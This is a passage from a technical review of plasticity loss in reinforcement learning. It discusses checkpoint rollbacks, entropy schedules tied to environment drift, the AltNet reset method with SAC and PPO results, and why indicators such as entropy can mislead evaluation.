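Training then resumes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, with both the model and the optimizer restored. The entropy bonus is now stronger, with a coefficient of 0.005, and the learning rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of the initial 2 × 10⁻⁶.

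Tai and colleagues report a run in which training returned to step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and validation accuracy at step 25 was higher than in the original continuation. This is encouraging but does not show that higher entropy caused the improvement, because the learning rate changed at the same time and no branch rolled back without changing either setting. The final accuracy of 42.3% came from an evaluation that allowed 75 rounds of tool use. With a limit of 50, the reported accuracy is 35.7%, so comparing branches is fair only if both have the same limit.

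A rollback discards everything the model has learned since the checkpoint. After the first five steps, generating the 512 attempts for each training step took an average of 25 minutes. Going back five steps therefore loses about two hours of generation, plus the time for the updates. The rule can also raise a false alarm when the model has solved its training problems, because the score then stays flat while entropy may keep falling.

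### Scheduling entropy by how much the environment changes

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, try to prevent a narrow policy from slowing adaptation in the first place. Their method adjusts the weight on policy entropy, λ, during training. If ξ is how far the best policy has just moved, their bound on lost reward includes a cost in each round of

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A small λ makes the agent slow to follow the change, and a large one makes it behave too randomly. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value, λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so a change four times as large calls for twice the entropy weight.

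The agent cannot observe ξ, so the method instead takes the 90th percentile of the critic's absolute errors in each batch and smooths it over time, which requires almost no computation. These errors tend to grow when the environment changes, but they also grow when a critic diverges, and more exploration may not fix that. The value estimates therefore need a separate check.

The theory does not fully cover the intended use. Its proof requires a learning rate that never decreases and sets the entropy weight proportional to that rate, so the entropy weight can never decrease. The method, however, is supposed to lower the entropy weight when the environment is stable.

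The experiments covered 12 tasks and four algorithms. In every combination, agents with the schedule regained their earlier performance faster after abrupt changes. Average recovery time fell from 14.0% to 7.7% of training for SAC and from 12.1% to 8.4% for PPO.

It is less clear that the schedule worked by responding to change. On standard simulated robots, it raised SAC's average performance by 24% even when nothing changed. Abrupt changes reduced SAC's performance by 30% with the schedule and 33% without it, and PPO's by 27% with it and 25% without it. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a better overall level of exploration. Comparing the schedule with a constant entropy weight equal to its average would help test this.

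### Resets and a second network

Resetting a network does not require knowing which weights are at fault, but it erases everything the network has learned. If the agent has a replay buffer, the reset network can learn from the stored experience, but performance drops in the meantime. *AltNet* avoids most of this drop by training two networks from a shared buffer while only one of them acts. At regular intervals, the algorithm resets the acting network and the other takes over.

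Each network keeps its weights for 200,000 updates. With one update per environment step, the networks switch roles every 100,000 steps, so a newly reset network trains for that long before it acts. The test used SAC on four simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds. The table gives the average return over all of training.

| Updates per step | Ordinary SAC | SAC with ordinary resets | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|
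| 1 | 430 | 467 | 543 |
| 4 | 409 | 565 | 617 |

Across the eight combinations of task and update rate, AltNet's confidence interval was entirely above that of ordinary SAC in six and that of ordinary resets in five. AltNet clearly outperformed an earlier ensemble method, which sometimes lets a newly reset network act, in only two.

Training two networks of the original size roughly doubles the computation for updates. Using smaller networks may avoid this, because performance barely changed when both were shrunk to match the size of one ordinary agent combined. The size of the replay buffer matters more, since performance on a running quadruped fell when the buffer held 400,000 transitions instead of a million.

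Performance on the quadruped also fell when resets stopped after 400,000 or 600,000 steps. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that SAC lost plasticity again after each reset, but less severely each time, which would favor frequent resets early on and fewer later. The two findings are compatible if later resets are still needed but can be less frequent. In their experiments with layer normalization, however, the loss did not become less severe with each reset.

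PPO has no replay buffer, so in *AltNet* the inactive PPO network learns from what the active one is doing. Over 10 million steps on the simulated ant, this gave nearly twice the return of ordinary PPO, while ordinary resets caused repeated collapses. These agents had no entropy bonus and stored σ as a trainable parameter that started at 1. If each reset restored σ as well as the weights, wider exploration could account for some of the gain. Resetting the weights but keeping σ would test this.

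### When the reading recovers and the agent does not

In SAC, *AltNet*'s resets lowered the weight norm and revived dormant units. Any full reset does both by construction, so these changes do not show whether the high weight norm or the dormant units had been limiting the agent's learning.

Optimizing an indicator directly makes it even less informative. Suppose a policy has probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and only the last action earns a reward. An intervention that changes them to (0.495, 0.495, 0.005, 0.005) raises entropy from 0.168 to 0.749 nats. It also halves the probability of the rewarded action, and with it that action's gradient component. An entropy-based alarm would switch off even though the agent would now learn more slowly.

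In real training, too, an indicator can improve when performance does not. Grieco and colleagues stopped the collapse by giving PPO a smaller learning rate, but this did not restore adaptation. Gulcehre and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that kept feature rank up, but returns got worse. In a preliminary experiment by Tai and colleagues, a stronger model guided the agent's choice of words for ten steps. The loss measuring the gap between the two models kept falling while the agent's validation score declined.

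A remedy needs to be judged by a measure it does not directly control. Task return can improve through better exploration alone, so a higher return does not show that the network has become more trainable. To test trainability, one can save checkpoints with and without the remedy and compare how quickly they fit the same new targets from the same stored data.
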